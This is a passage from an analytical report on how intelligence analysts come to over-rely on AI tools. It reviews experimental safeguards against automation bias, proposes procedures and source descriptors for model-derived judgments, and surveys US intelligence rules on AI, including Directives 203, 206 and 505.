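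No published experiment seems to have compared analysts' calibration with and without a matrix filled in by a model. One could adapt the British design by giving some analysts a blank matrix, some a model's matrix, and some a model's matrix only after they had completed their own. All of them would then state a probability for each hypothesis. The exercise should include a false row and a repeated source, because a model's ability to fill in a large matrix is little help if analysts don't notice such flaws.

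## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance on software?

Researchers have tested several safeguards, mostly on members of the public. These include having people record a judgment before they see the software's output, forced pauses, explanations, confidence figures, warnings and personal responsibility for errors. A good safeguard helps people reject wrong advice without making them reject right advice. Forced reflection has some of the best evidence, though it has failed in at least one setting. Explanations often just make people agree with the software more.

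### Why lower trust is not enough

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. They were right 62% to 67% of the time, depending on what the screen showed, so they would have done better by always following the AI. If a warning had caused ten more overrides per hundred decisions, with the same split between correct and wrong advice, it would have added about seven errors and corrected about three.

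When most of the software's alerts are false, most overrides will be correct. But if only one depot alert in ten is right, an analyst who rejected every alert would be right 90% of the time and would dismiss every depot the software had found.

### Forced reflection

"Cognitive forcing" designs interrupt people who would otherwise accept advice automatically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75% of the time. In some rounds, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. In other rounds, they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it.

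| Correct answers | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (implied by the averages) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection more than tripled correct answers on meals the AI got wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. They also seem to have followed correct advice slightly less often, which is why overall accuracy hardly changed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that these designs reduce reliance on both right and wrong advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a pause.

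Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, did worse when it was wrong. An agency that chose its software based on analysts' preferences could therefore pick the version that misled them most.

Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists cognitive forcing among the measures with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI advice.

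### Who should judge first?

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies, five of them on national security. In one of the 35, people who saw an AI's judgment of a defendant's guilt before making their own were more likely to adopt its mistakes. In another, doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first were more accurate overall but more easily misled when it was wrong. Doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their own answer, or trusted the AI too much after it had agreed with them.

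Whether the AI or the doctor went first made little overall difference in a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. They scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor went first, against 75% without AI. The AI-first group did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps. These figures don't separate cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following its advice was usually sensible.

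In the same trial, the program was supposed to analyze each case independently, but in the second group it received the doctor's answer along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% when the AI had. A weapons analyst who typed "probably a depot" into such a program could get the same answer back and mistake it for an independent assessment.

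### Why explanations persuade without helping

In the used-car experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept right advice but did not help them reject wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues also tested a display that added the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details, and it made people follow the advice more often whether it was right or wrong. When Cohen and colleagues used verbal logic problems, a language model's explanation helped people both accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

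| Task and what the display added | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Used cars: explanation | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Used cars: separate assessments | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| Verbal logic: language model's explanation | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |
| Verbal logic: human expert's explanation | 62.5% → 68.3% | 27.5% → 36.2% |
| Verbal logic: probability of each answer | 62.5% → 55.0% | 27.5% → 35.0% |

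Explanations persuade partly because a language model can usually generate an argument for whatever answer it has given. If it writes a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, a convincing explanation raises the odds that an answer is right by only about 6% (0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06), but a reader may take it as much stronger evidence. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without evaluating the explanation itself.

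*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone. An explanation such as "The fence and vents are typical of chemical storage" is not that easy to check unless the analyst already knows how often fertilizer stores have the same features.

Explanations that point to specific evidence may reduce over-reliance more than general reasoning does. Gor and colleagues found that trivia players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited particular clues in the question. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while cited sources encouraged people to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

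The separate assessments of cars resemble those from a system that combines satellite images with intercepts. The assessments changed participants' decisions only when they agreed with each other. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Participants could not have known this, and it was reasonable for them to expect the AI to be more accurate when the assessments agreed.

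The benefit also depends on how often the software is right. If the effects on each kind of advice stayed the same, separate assessments would reduce overall accuracy whenever the AI was right less than about 55% of the time. With depot alerts that were right one time in ten, separate assessments would lead to about five fewer correct decisions per hundred.

### Displays of uncertainty

Confidence figures have helped in some experiments but not in others. They did not significantly improve on a plain explanation in the meal experiment. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had 272 people use an AI's predictions to judge whether Californians earned more than $80,000. Some saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and others saw how often it had been right about similar people. Both figures helped participants tell when to trust the AI, and its record on similar people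 seemed slightly more helpful.

However, those participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which weapons analysts rarely do. Analysts' software may also produce less reliable confidence scores. When the trivia players and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers would have been little better than chance. A record of the model's performance on similar sites might be more useful to an analyst, particularly if it shows when the model has never been tested in the country concerned.

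Software can also withhold advice when its confidence is low. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that advised on every financial decision with one that sometimes withheld advice. Much like weapons analysts, participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Withholding some advice made people who considered themselves experts accept more of the rest, apparently because weighing each recommendation was tiring. It tended to make others accept less.

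The advice in that experiment was always sound, so the experiment could not show whether silence helps people reject bad advice. In a search for depots, the software would also need to distinguish "found nothing" from "could not judge".

### Warnings and accountability

Romeo and Conti describe a hiring experiment with 93 participants, in which people checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly after being warned that it could make mistakes. Stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. The people who checked more also chose better candidates, but they may have been more careful in general.

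Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested how assigning responsibility affected 96 doctors, who diagnosed ten written cases before and after seeing advice from GPT-5.2. Telling doctors they were fully responsible did not improve their accuracy (59.6%, against 59.2% in the control group). Telling them they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers widened the gap between their confidence and accuracy from 15 to 38 percentage points.

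Reminders of responsibility that appeared when the doctor and the AI disagreed worked much better, raising accuracy to 71.7%. This is promising, but each group had only 24 doctors. The results also don't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so the reminders may have helped doctors recognize errors or just persuaded more of them to follow a capable AI. The reminders could not help when the doctor and the AI made the same mistake, because the program moved to the next case whenever they agreed.

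### A procedure for weapons analysts

A weapons analyst may judge only a few dozen alerts a year and seldom learns whether those judgments were correct, so the agency has to create feedback. It could combine four measures to do this.

In the invented case, the imagery analyst would begin with a blind judgment, looking at the picture of the industrial complex without the box, label or score. The analyst would write down the chances that the four buildings are a depot, a fertilizer store or something else, note the reasons, and lock the entry before seeing the model's output. If the analyst then raised the chance of a depot from 30% to 70% without citing a new feature, a reviewer could see how much of the judgment rested on the software. The locked entry should not be given to any language model used on the case.

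Analysts would not be judging blind if they received only flagged sites, because they would know each picture had triggered an alert. The agency would need to mix in unflagged sites, some chosen at random, which would also give it a chance of finding depots the model had missed.

The agency would also mix archived cases with known answers into analysts' normal work, much as airports insert fictitious threat images into baggage scans. The software's output would be correct in some cases and include false alerts or missed depots in others. Analysts would learn the answer after each case, and someone outside the team would keep the test sites out of real reports. Managers should explain that the tests contain more software errors than normal work, so that analysts don't learn to distrust the model too much.

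An analyst who took one test a week for 40 weeks, with wrong software outputs in half the tests, would have 20 chances to resist an error. If the analyst followed the software in 10 of those 20, their true rate of accepting wrong outputs could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. The tests are therefore better for assessing a whole team than for grading individuals.

For judgments that could lead to military action, a second team would work without the tool. It would start from the original images and reports, without seeing the first team's draft. It would also have to choose its own intercepts, because a program's ranking could mislead both teams in the same way. Analysts could then look for more evidence on the points where the teams disagreed, since the disagreement alone would not show which team was right.

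Finally, analysts would log every decision to accept or override the software, with their probabilities before and after seeing its output and the reason for any change. The log should include sites where the software found nothing. A high override rate could mean that analysts are careful, that they are averse to algorithms, or that the model is poor, and the test cases would help managers tell which.

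### Costs and missing evidence

Among doctors in the medical trial who followed the instructions, answering first added only 92 seconds to a case that otherwise took about ten and a half minutes. Intelligence work is slower. The table shows how much time answering first could add each year for a unit of ten analysts who each work 1,600 hours and together judge 300 alerts. These workloads are assumed.

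| Measure | Assumed work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judgment | 30 extra minutes per alert | 150 |
| Unflagged sites | 100 sites, 2 hours each | 200 |
| Test cases | 40 cases: 10 hours each to prepare, 1 hour each for ten analysts | 800 |
| Second team | 10 judgments, three analysts for 80 hours each | 2,400 |
| Log | 10 minutes for each of 400 sites | 67 |
| **Total** | | **3,617** |

The total equals about 2.3 full-time analysts, or 23% of the unit's time. The second team accounts for two-thirds of that, so an agency short of staff could use a second team for fewer judgments and keep the other safeguards.

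No published field trial seems to have tested any of these measures on weapons analysts. The evidence for blind judgment comes from online tasks and simulated medical cases. Airports routinely use fictitious threats, but it is uncertain how much these improve detection. Second readers are standard in breast screening, but a reading there takes minutes, whereas a weapons assessment can take weeks. No experiment seems to have tested whether keeping an override log improves judgment.

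An agency could test blind judgment on its own staff by introducing it for half the analysts and giving everyone the same test cases. Suppose it reduced the share of wrong outputs that analysts followed from 50% to 30%. Detecting that difference would take about 93 wrong-output cases in each group, which five analysts per group could complete in a year at 20 cases each. The agency would need somewhat more cases in practice, because answers from the same analyst tend to be similar.

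## What must readers be told about an algorithm used as a source?

Safeguards in the analyst's office help policymakers only if the finished report includes what the analyst learned. A policymaker who reads that four buildings are probably a depot cannot rerun the image model or open the log of overrides, and has only the source note to judge the claim by. US sourcing rules, which call for evidence of reliability, have explicitly covered some AI tools since December 2024. One agency now labels imagery products made without human involvement, but the label shows only that a machine did the work.

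### What the estimate's readers learned about Curveball

The case of Curveball, the human source behind the worst error on Iraq's biological weapons, shows why readers need a source note. Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who defected to Germany and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. German intelligence questioned him and shared his account with the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* reports that CIA officials embraced the account, although they could not confirm it or interview him until a year after the invasion.

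The key judgments of the October 2002 estimate stated that Baghdad "has mobile facilities" for producing biological agents, but did not mention that this claim came mainly from one man. The WMD Commission explained, in a passage reprinted by the website 911plus, that the reports of mobile laboratories were instrumental in raising the agencies' assessment of Iraq's biological weapons. In the late 1990s, the agencies had judged that Iraq *could* have such weapons, and by 2002 they wrote that Iraq *has* them.

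The DIA never tried to validate Curveball, which the WMD Commission (also known as the Silberman-Robb Commission) called a major failure. Signs of trouble had appeared well before the estimate, though they suggested unstable behavior more than lying. The commission concluded that analysts should have been more skeptical and should have conveyed that skepticism (findings reprinted by 911plus). Instead they were "unduly wedded to a source that supported their assumptions" (quoted by OnTheIssues). After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no mobile biological weapons facilities, the commission reported.

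A frank note could have been short: "This claim comes mainly from one defector. US officers cannot question him, nobody has validated his account, and his behavior has raised concerns." A member of Congress who read it would have known that an unqualified statement about Iraq's weapons depended mostly on one man's unverified account, though not that he was lying.

### Directive 206

US agencies now have to provide such notes. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 206) was issued in 2015 to replace a 2007 version, so neither version applied to the drafters in 2002. The directive sets out three main ways for analysts to describe their sources.

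| Form | What it gives the reader | Status in the products it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | A numbered endnote identifying a source that the text cites or a judgment depends on | Required |
| Source descriptor | A short note on what affects the quality or credibility of that source | Required, in the text or the endnote |
| Source summary statement | The strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together, including which ones corroborate or contradict each other | Strongly encouraged |

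A descriptor can cover a source's access, expertise, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and whether someone may be trying to deceive the collector. For Curveball, it would have covered the failure to validate him. The summary statement would have been just as useful, because analysts should use it to identify the sources that matter most to the key judgments.

The directive has weaknesses that would have mattered in 2002. Analysts must take an intelligence source's descriptor from the original report, and must mark and explain any substantial change to it. If the DIA's reports had omitted the signs of instability, an analyst who copied the descriptor would have omitted them too. ODNI also requires agencies to remove sourcing information from products they release to the public, so readers of the public white paper of October 2002 would have learned no more about Curveball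 than they did.

The directive does not mention algorithms, but its definition of a source is broad enough to include their output. A source can be a person, a document, a database or any other data that contributes to the analysis. An image model's alert fits that definition if a judgment depends on it.

The directive's citation rules are harder to apply to a program that only sorts material. In the invented case, software ranked the intercepts, so nobody read most of them. No judgment cites an unread intercept, and the directive's optional background citations may not be used merely to show how widely analysts searched. The summary statement is the best place to say that analysts read only the 5% of intercepts the program ranked highest. Otherwise, if the report mentions no contrary evidence, readers might assume that someone looked for it.

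### How Standard 206-01 treats AI

ODNI issued more specific rules on December 2, 2024. Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 applies Directive 206 to public and commercial data and replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. The older version did not mention AI, but the new one defines it broadly enough to include a classifier that finds objects in images and a language model that summarizes reports.

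Pangea Research, which publishes guides to open-source intelligence, explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source and requires enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed. For an image classifier, these details include the training data, the accuracy rate and the threshold (the score at which the tool raises an alert). For a generative model, they include the version, the prompt and any standing instructions, because changing any of these can change the answer. Zubic's *ICS 206–01* has a similar checklist of what analysts should record: the tool's name and version, its relevant settings, the source of its training data, and performance measures such as precision and recall.

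Recall is the share of real targets that a tool flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. An analyst could report both figures accurately and still mislead readers, because precision depends on prevalence, as does the meaning of a model score. A detector that flags 90% of depots and 5% of other sites has a precision of 95% in a test where half the sites are depots, but only 15% in a country where 1% are. A citation that gives only the test figure would make a weak alert look almost certain. The false alarm rate (5% in this example) is more useful to report, because a reader can combine it with any prevalence.

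Pangea Research compares a model's training data to an informant's access, its accuracy to his reliability, and its known failures to his limitations. The comparison is helpful, but agencies can't tell readers the same things about a model as about an informant. An agency can test a model on thousands of sites with known answers, which nobody could have done with Curveball. But an interviewer can ask an informant how he knows something and check the answer, while an image classifier may give only a label and a score. Readers should expect much better statistics about a model than about a person, but less explanation of any one claim.

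The standard also leaves gaps because it covers only publicly and commercially available information and the intelligence analysts derive from it. This includes photographs from commercial satellites but apparently not those from government spy satellites. An agency that ran the same detector on both would have detailed AI citation rules for the commercial photographs but only Directive 206's general terms for the secret ones.

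A finished assessment must include full descriptors, but an internal research database requires only good record-keeping. An alert could stay in such a database for a year with no error rates attached, and an analyst who then found it might be unable to write an adequate descriptor.

### The "machine-generated GEOINT" label

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) uses a simpler form of disclosure. Frank Whitworth, then its director, announced in 2025 that a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) now surrounds every AI-generated product. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the template includes a matrix showing whether a machine analyzed the image, disseminated the product, or both. Software fills it in automatically. The agency has not published the template or its full wording.

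The distinction in the matrix helps readers judge an identification. If a person identified the buildings and a machine only sent out the report, readers can trust the identification as much as that analyst's other work, but if a machine identified the buildings, readers have a different question to ask. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know which had happened so that they could "possibly ask additional questions".

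But NGA's label covers only how the product was made and does not answer those questions. A detector that is right nine times in ten and one that is right one time in twenty would carry the same label. Pfaff draws a related distinction in an article on generative AI, writing that analysts must evaluate both how the intelligence was produced and how reliable it is.

NGA may already have much of the missing information. *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025), a speech published by the agency, describes its program for accrediting image models. The program includes criteria for a "model card", a standard summary of a model, and had accredited two models by May 2025. If the card includes test results, software could copy them into each product along with the label. This would have to be automated because the agency's models produce millions of detections a day.

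Air University's *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* proposes that the Air Force go further. Any document written with generative AI would disclose that fact, cite each generated passage and certify that a person had verified it. Unlike NGA's label, certification gives readers a person who vouches for the content. However, it is only as reliable as the checking, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that people often check poorly.

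### A descriptor for a centrifuge plant detector

An adequate descriptor can still be fairly short. Suppose an image classifier flags an industrial site as a possible centrifuge plant. The endnote might read:

> This alert came from version 3.2 of an image classifier, run on commercial satellite images on May 4. Its developers trained it on 14 known centrifuge plants and 6,000 other industrial sites. In a test on new sites, it flagged 8 of 10 centrifuge plants and wrongly flagged 60 of 2,000 other sites (3%). It raises an alert at a score of 0.80 or higher. This site scored 0.91, which is not the probability that it is a centrifuge plant. The classifier examined 1,500 industrial sites in this country and flagged 46. One imagery analyst, who knew about the alert, judged this site consistent with either a centrifuge plant or a data center. Nobody has tested the classifier on sites in this country,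 on underground plants, or on deliberately disguised plants.

The false alarm rate is the most informative part. At 3%, the classifier should wrongly flag about 45 of 1,500 ordinary sites, so 46 alerts are roughly what it would produce if the country had no centrifuge plant. If exactly one of the 1,500 sites is a plant and the test results hold, a flagged site has slightly less than a 2% chance of being it. That is about 26 times the chance for a site picked at random, which is a good reason to photograph the site again but a very poor basis for an accusation.

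Readers also need to know how many plants were in the test. Detecting eight out of ten gives a measured detection rate of 80%, but with so few plants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A reader should therefore not be reassured when the classifier finds nothing. A larger test would be hard to run because the world has few centrifuge plants, and the best-hidden ones are missing from any list.

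Readers can use the details of the human review to judge how much it added. The analyst knew about the alert, so the review was not an independent second opinion. The analyst also could not tell whether the facility was a centrifuge plant or a data center, because both can have large halls, heavy cooling and tight security.

An analyst in a hurry might replace all of this with "AI analysis indicates that the site is a centrifuge plant". A reader cannot tell from that sentence whether a classifier examined a photograph or a chatbot summarized some newspaper articles. The word "indicates" also suggests that the evidence favors a centrifuge plant, which is not true in this example.

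Few policymakers will read a long endnote. Directive 206 addresses this by calling for the descriptor to appear in the text as well when the text cites a source directly. A one-sentence version could read: "An image model flagged the site, but it also flags about 3% of ordinary industrial sites, and the analyst who checked the image could not rule out a data center." This omits the training data and version number, which mainly matter to other analysts, and keeps the facts most likely to change a decision.

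### Secret training data and changing models

Companies that sell AI tools may refuse to disclose their training data. Pangea Research explains that when a provider is not the original source of its data, Standard 206-01 calls for a citation to include who created the data, where it is hosted and how the provider has altered it. If the company won't reveal this, the analyst should say so plainly in the descriptor.

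An agency can test a secretive company's model to measure its error rates, but the results may overstate the model's accuracy if the test includes sites used in training. Suppose the model flags eight of ten known centrifuge plants, including all six that the company used to train it. It then found only two of the four plants that were not in its training data. The company could prevent this mistake by showing its list of training sites to a trusted tester, even if it kept the list from everyone else. If no one outside the company has seen the list, the descriptor should warn that the test may have included training sites.

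Models also change after analysts cite them. Suppose version 3.3 of the classifier gives the site a score of 0.55, below the threshold for an alert. The original citation is still accurate, since version 3.2 did flag the site, but anyone relying on the assessment would want to know about the new score. Directive 206 does not require agencies to tell earlier readers about such a change. The same problem arises with informants. According to the Los Angeles Times, the CIA refused to admit its error about Curveball until May 2004, 14 months after the invasion.

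The directive does require agencies to keep a record of sources that may change or disappear, such as web pages and chat transcripts. They must keep it for at least one year. For products such as National Intelligence Estimates, they must keep it longer, for as long as the judgments are meant to remain valid, up to five years. These periods are short for weapons intelligence. The WMD Commission reported two and a half years after the Iraq estimate. On that timeline, an agency that quoted a chatbot in an ordinary assessment could delete the record a year and a half before the commission reported.

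A saved output lets investigators confirm that an analyst quoted a language model correctly. But if the company has since withdrawn that version of the model, they can't reword the question to see whether the answer changes. For judgments that might lead to military action, an agency should keep a working copy of the model, or at least record the results of repeated runs at the time.

### Several summaries of one report

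Software can make one source look like several. Suppose a defector tells a foreign service that a country has a hidden centrifuge plant. Three agencies receive the report, and each uses a language model to summarize it for a different product. One product mentions "a source with access", another "reporting on undeclared enrichment" and the third "indications of a covert facility". An all-source analyst who reads all three may conclude that several sources agree.

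This can greatly inflate a judgment. Suppose the analyst initially gives the plant a 20% chance of existing, and that such a report is four times as likely if the plant exists as if it doesn't. The initial odds are 1 to 4, and one report raises them to even, a 50% chance. If the analyst mistakes the summaries for three independent reports, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%, even though the summaries only paraphrase the same report.

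Intelligence agencies had this problem long before language models, as the president's daily briefs on Iraq showed. But people who copy a report tend to leave recognizable phrases, while a language model can reword it so thoroughly that nobody notices the common origin. A model may also merge the defector's claim with an unrelated report, producing a summary that is part new evidence and part repetition.

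Following Directive 206 would fix most of this problem. A citation should refer to the most original source that presents the information, so all three summaries should lead back to the same report number. The analyst would then have one citation instead of three, with the descriptor the foreign service wrote for its defector. The summary statement should also identify which sources are "meaningfully corroborative", and it should not count these three summaries among them.

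This works only if each summary keeps the numbers of the original reports. Agencies could have the software attach them automatically and block any summary that lacks them. A separate program could then count how many distinct originals support each judgment. An analyst would still have to look for cases the program would miss, such as two informants who had heard the same rumor or a newspaper that had printed a leaked version of the defector's story.

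### Does disclosure change readers' trust?

There seems to be no public test of how NGA's label affects readers of its products. Experiments on machine advice suggest that merely revealing a machine's role could raise or lower trust. Doing so made members of the public more receptive in the study by Logg and colleagues but made the senior British officials in the Alan Turing Institute's exercise more wary, and neither response depended on how reliable the machine was.

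Information about reliability may work better, at least for readers who know how to use it. The West Point cadets took account of how thoroughly an AI had been tested, but comparable civilians hardly did. Some intelligence readers may not resemble the cadets. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a primer for all-source analysts, argues that most analysts receive little training in what AI tools' outputs represent. Policymakers probably receive even less of this training.

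A detailed descriptor could increase trust in a poor detector, just as longer explanations increased trust in language models in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. A reader who sees a version number, a threshold and two test results may be impressed by the engineering and overlook the 45 expected false alarms. Analysts could reduce that risk by stating the expected number of false alarms in the descriptor's first sentence.

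## What rules govern AI-derived judgments in finished intelligence?

Sourcing rules cover how US analysts describe an AI tool's output, and other rules cover how they reason from it and who answers for the result. The main rules are in Directive 203, which set standards for all analysis in 2015, and Directive 505, which set policy on AI in 2025. Both still seem to be in force as of December 2026, but President Trump has rescinded the risk framework that Directive 505 relies on, and the government does not seem to have published a replacement. No public rule explains how a model score should affect analytic confidence.

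### Which rules are in force

| Rule | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 (analytic standards) | January 2015 | Apparently in force |
| Directive 206 and Standard 206-01 (sourcing) | January 2015 and December 2024 | Apparently in force |
| Directive 505 (AI) | January 2025, later amended | Apparently in force, but parts rely on rescinded documents |
| National Security Memorandum 25 and its AI framework | October 2024 | Rescinded on June 5, 2026 |
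| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | June 2026 | In force, but with no public sign of the AI governance policy it ordered |
| 50 U.S.C. 3334m (AI policies for intelligence agencies) | December 2022, amended in 2023 and 2025 | In force |

The three directives apparently remain in force, but the best public evidence is a pair of lists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* still included all three in July 2026. ODNI's list of the same name included them in April, under a notice that the agencies' policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction". No successor to any of them seems to have appeared since. A listing isn't conclusive, though, since an official web page, *AI Ethics*, still offered the 2024 framework in July, a month after the president had rescinded it.

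### Analytic standards written before the software

Directive 203 carries out a 2004 law. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the law required ODNI to assign someone to ensure that finished intelligence is timely, objective and "independent of political considerations", and that it follows proper tradecraft. ODNI wrote the directive to govern both the production and evaluation of analysis. None of its nine tradecraft standards mentions AI, but several apply to AI-derived judgments.

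One standard requires analysts to separate intelligence information from assumptions and judgments. The image model's label, "possible chemical weapons storage", is an inference based on the assumption that depots in this country look like those in the training pictures. An analyst who writes "imagery shows a depot" has therefore presented a judgment as information. The sensible reading of the standard treats any label stating a building's purpose as a judgment and a description such as "four buildings and a fence" as information. ODNI has not publicly adopted that reading or any other.

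Analysts must also consider plausible alternatives, especially when much is uncertain. A classifier can choose only among the labels its developers gave it. If those are "depot" and "other", the analyst has to raise the possibility that the site is a fertilizer store. An analyst could probably meet the standard with a list of alternatives from a language model, because the directive does not require a person to think of them.

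Two further standards would expose weaknesses in a model if analysts applied them strictly. Analysts must explain what makes a judgment uncertain, which should include the fact that nobody has tested the model in the country concerned. They must also explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. If a new version of the model no longer flags the site, analysts should tell readers so, but this standard requires it only if they write another assessment.

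### What Directive 505 requires

Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, signed ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. A comparison with the original text shows that a later amendment removed the role of the agencies' diversity office but did not change the rules on analysis.

Under the amended version, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. They must be able to review and challenge an AI finding, and to reject or replace it when appropriate. These provisions assign responsibility for mistakes but may do little to prevent them. In Liu and Wu's experiment, telling doctors that they were fully responsible for a diagnosis did not make them more accurate. The right to reject a model's label also helps little when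 an analyst has only ten minutes and nothing to check the label against.

The directive's third main rule requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. ODNI does not define "substantially influenced". The table shows how the rule might apply to the invented case of the four buildings.

| What the software did | Must the agency tell the reader? |
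|---|---|
| Planned the satellite pass | Probably not, since it affected which pictures exist and not what they show |
| Labeled the four buildings | Yes |
| Translated the intercepts | Yes |
| Ranked the intercepts | Unclear, since it affected only which ones analysts read |
| Summarized the local press | Yes, unless it was a free public tool |
| Drafted the assessment | Unclear once an analyst has rewritten the draft |
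| Answered the adviser's question | Only if the chatbot was working for an intelligence agency |

The ranking is the most troubling of the unclear cases. If the program put the only intercept that mentions fertilizer at the bottom of the list, it changed the assessment more than any translation did, but it altered no text that could carry a watermark.

Apart from its provision for a common risk framework, Directive 505 does not cover AI that anyone can use without charge, provided that the agency uses it lawfully, on the same terms as the public and without modifying it. An analyst who summarizes foreign newspapers with a free chatbot may therefore have no duty under the directive to tell readers that AI was used, although the sourcing rules for public information would still apply. Other exceptions cover tests of products that an agency is considering buying and a parent department's AI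 that is unrelated to intelligence. Agencies may also withhold the notice of AI use to protect operations, sources and methods, or security. That is reasonable for a secret sensor, but an agency could use the same grounds to avoid an embarrassing label.

### Waivers, registry and audits

The directive's other safeguards work inside the agencies. Each agency may waive the minimum practices for managing AI risk, and the directive does not require prior approval from outside the agency. The agency normally has three days to report a waiver to the chief AI officer for all the intelligence agencies, who passes it to ODNI's civil liberties office.

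Each agency must also enter its models in a central registry that staff across the agencies can search. An all-source analyst who receives an alert from another agency's model and doesn't know how good the model is could check the registry, if the entries include that information. ODNI let the chief AI officer decide what the entries contain and did not require error rates.

Agencies must audit their AI periodically and test it for unexpected changes in performance, but they set the intervals themselves and use their own staff to review the results. When an agency expects to change a model in a way that could seriously disrupt another agency's work, it must normally give the chief AI officer 30 days' notice. The officer may share the notice with the other agencies, but it doesn't go to policymakers who have already read an assessment based on the old version.

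Directive 505 relies on Directive 203 for how analysts should reason from a model's output. It requires agencies to design AI so that analysts can follow the analytic standards, and it leaves "analytic bias" to the older directive. ODNI wrote those standards when few analysts used AI tools.

### The framework that disappeared

The 2024 memorandum, which AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* summarizes as an effort to ensure responsible AI use and international collaboration, came with a framework for managing AI risk in national security. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, notes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the framework prohibited certain uses. One prohibition directly affected finished intelligence by barring agencies from issuing analysis based solely on AI output without a warning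 that made this clear to readers. That rule was still in force when the CIA disclosed its first AI-generated report in April 2026, though the public does not know whether the report needed or carried a warning.

President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" on June 5, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Directive 505 still relies on the two 2024 documents. It requires ODNI's own risk framework to include, at a minimum, their practices and restrictions, and agencies must also base their impact assessments on them. ODNI may have written its framework before June, in which case agencies could still be following it, but ODNI does not seem to have published one.

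Directive 505 probably survived the president's rescission of "associated guidance," although that phrase could be read broadly enough to include it, since the directive was meant to advance the 2024 memorandum's goals. ODNI issued the directive under the National Security Act, as well as a later statute and an older executive order, and did not list the memorandum among its authorities. The new memorandum also directs agency heads to update their existing policies once new guidance arrives, which would make little sense if those policies had already lapsed. If the directive did survive, the duty to tell readers about AI still applies, but the separate ban on unlabeled machine-written analysis no longer does. Unlike that ban, Directive 505 lets agencies withhold notice for operational or security reasons.

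The White House ordered a new policy for governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by September 3. No public version seems to have appeared, so the policy may be secret or late. It may not help analysts even when it is issued, because one of its two authors is the Committee on National Security Systems, whose work the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) describes mainly in terms of cybersecurity.

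The new memorandum does require AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, a standard that *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, finds precise. But the memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". A depot detector could meet that definition and still give mostly false alerts where depots are rare. The memorandum also orders training on AI's capabilities and limitations, due by October 3, which may do more to keep people from assuming that a reliable detector's alerts are usually correct.

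### What Congress requires

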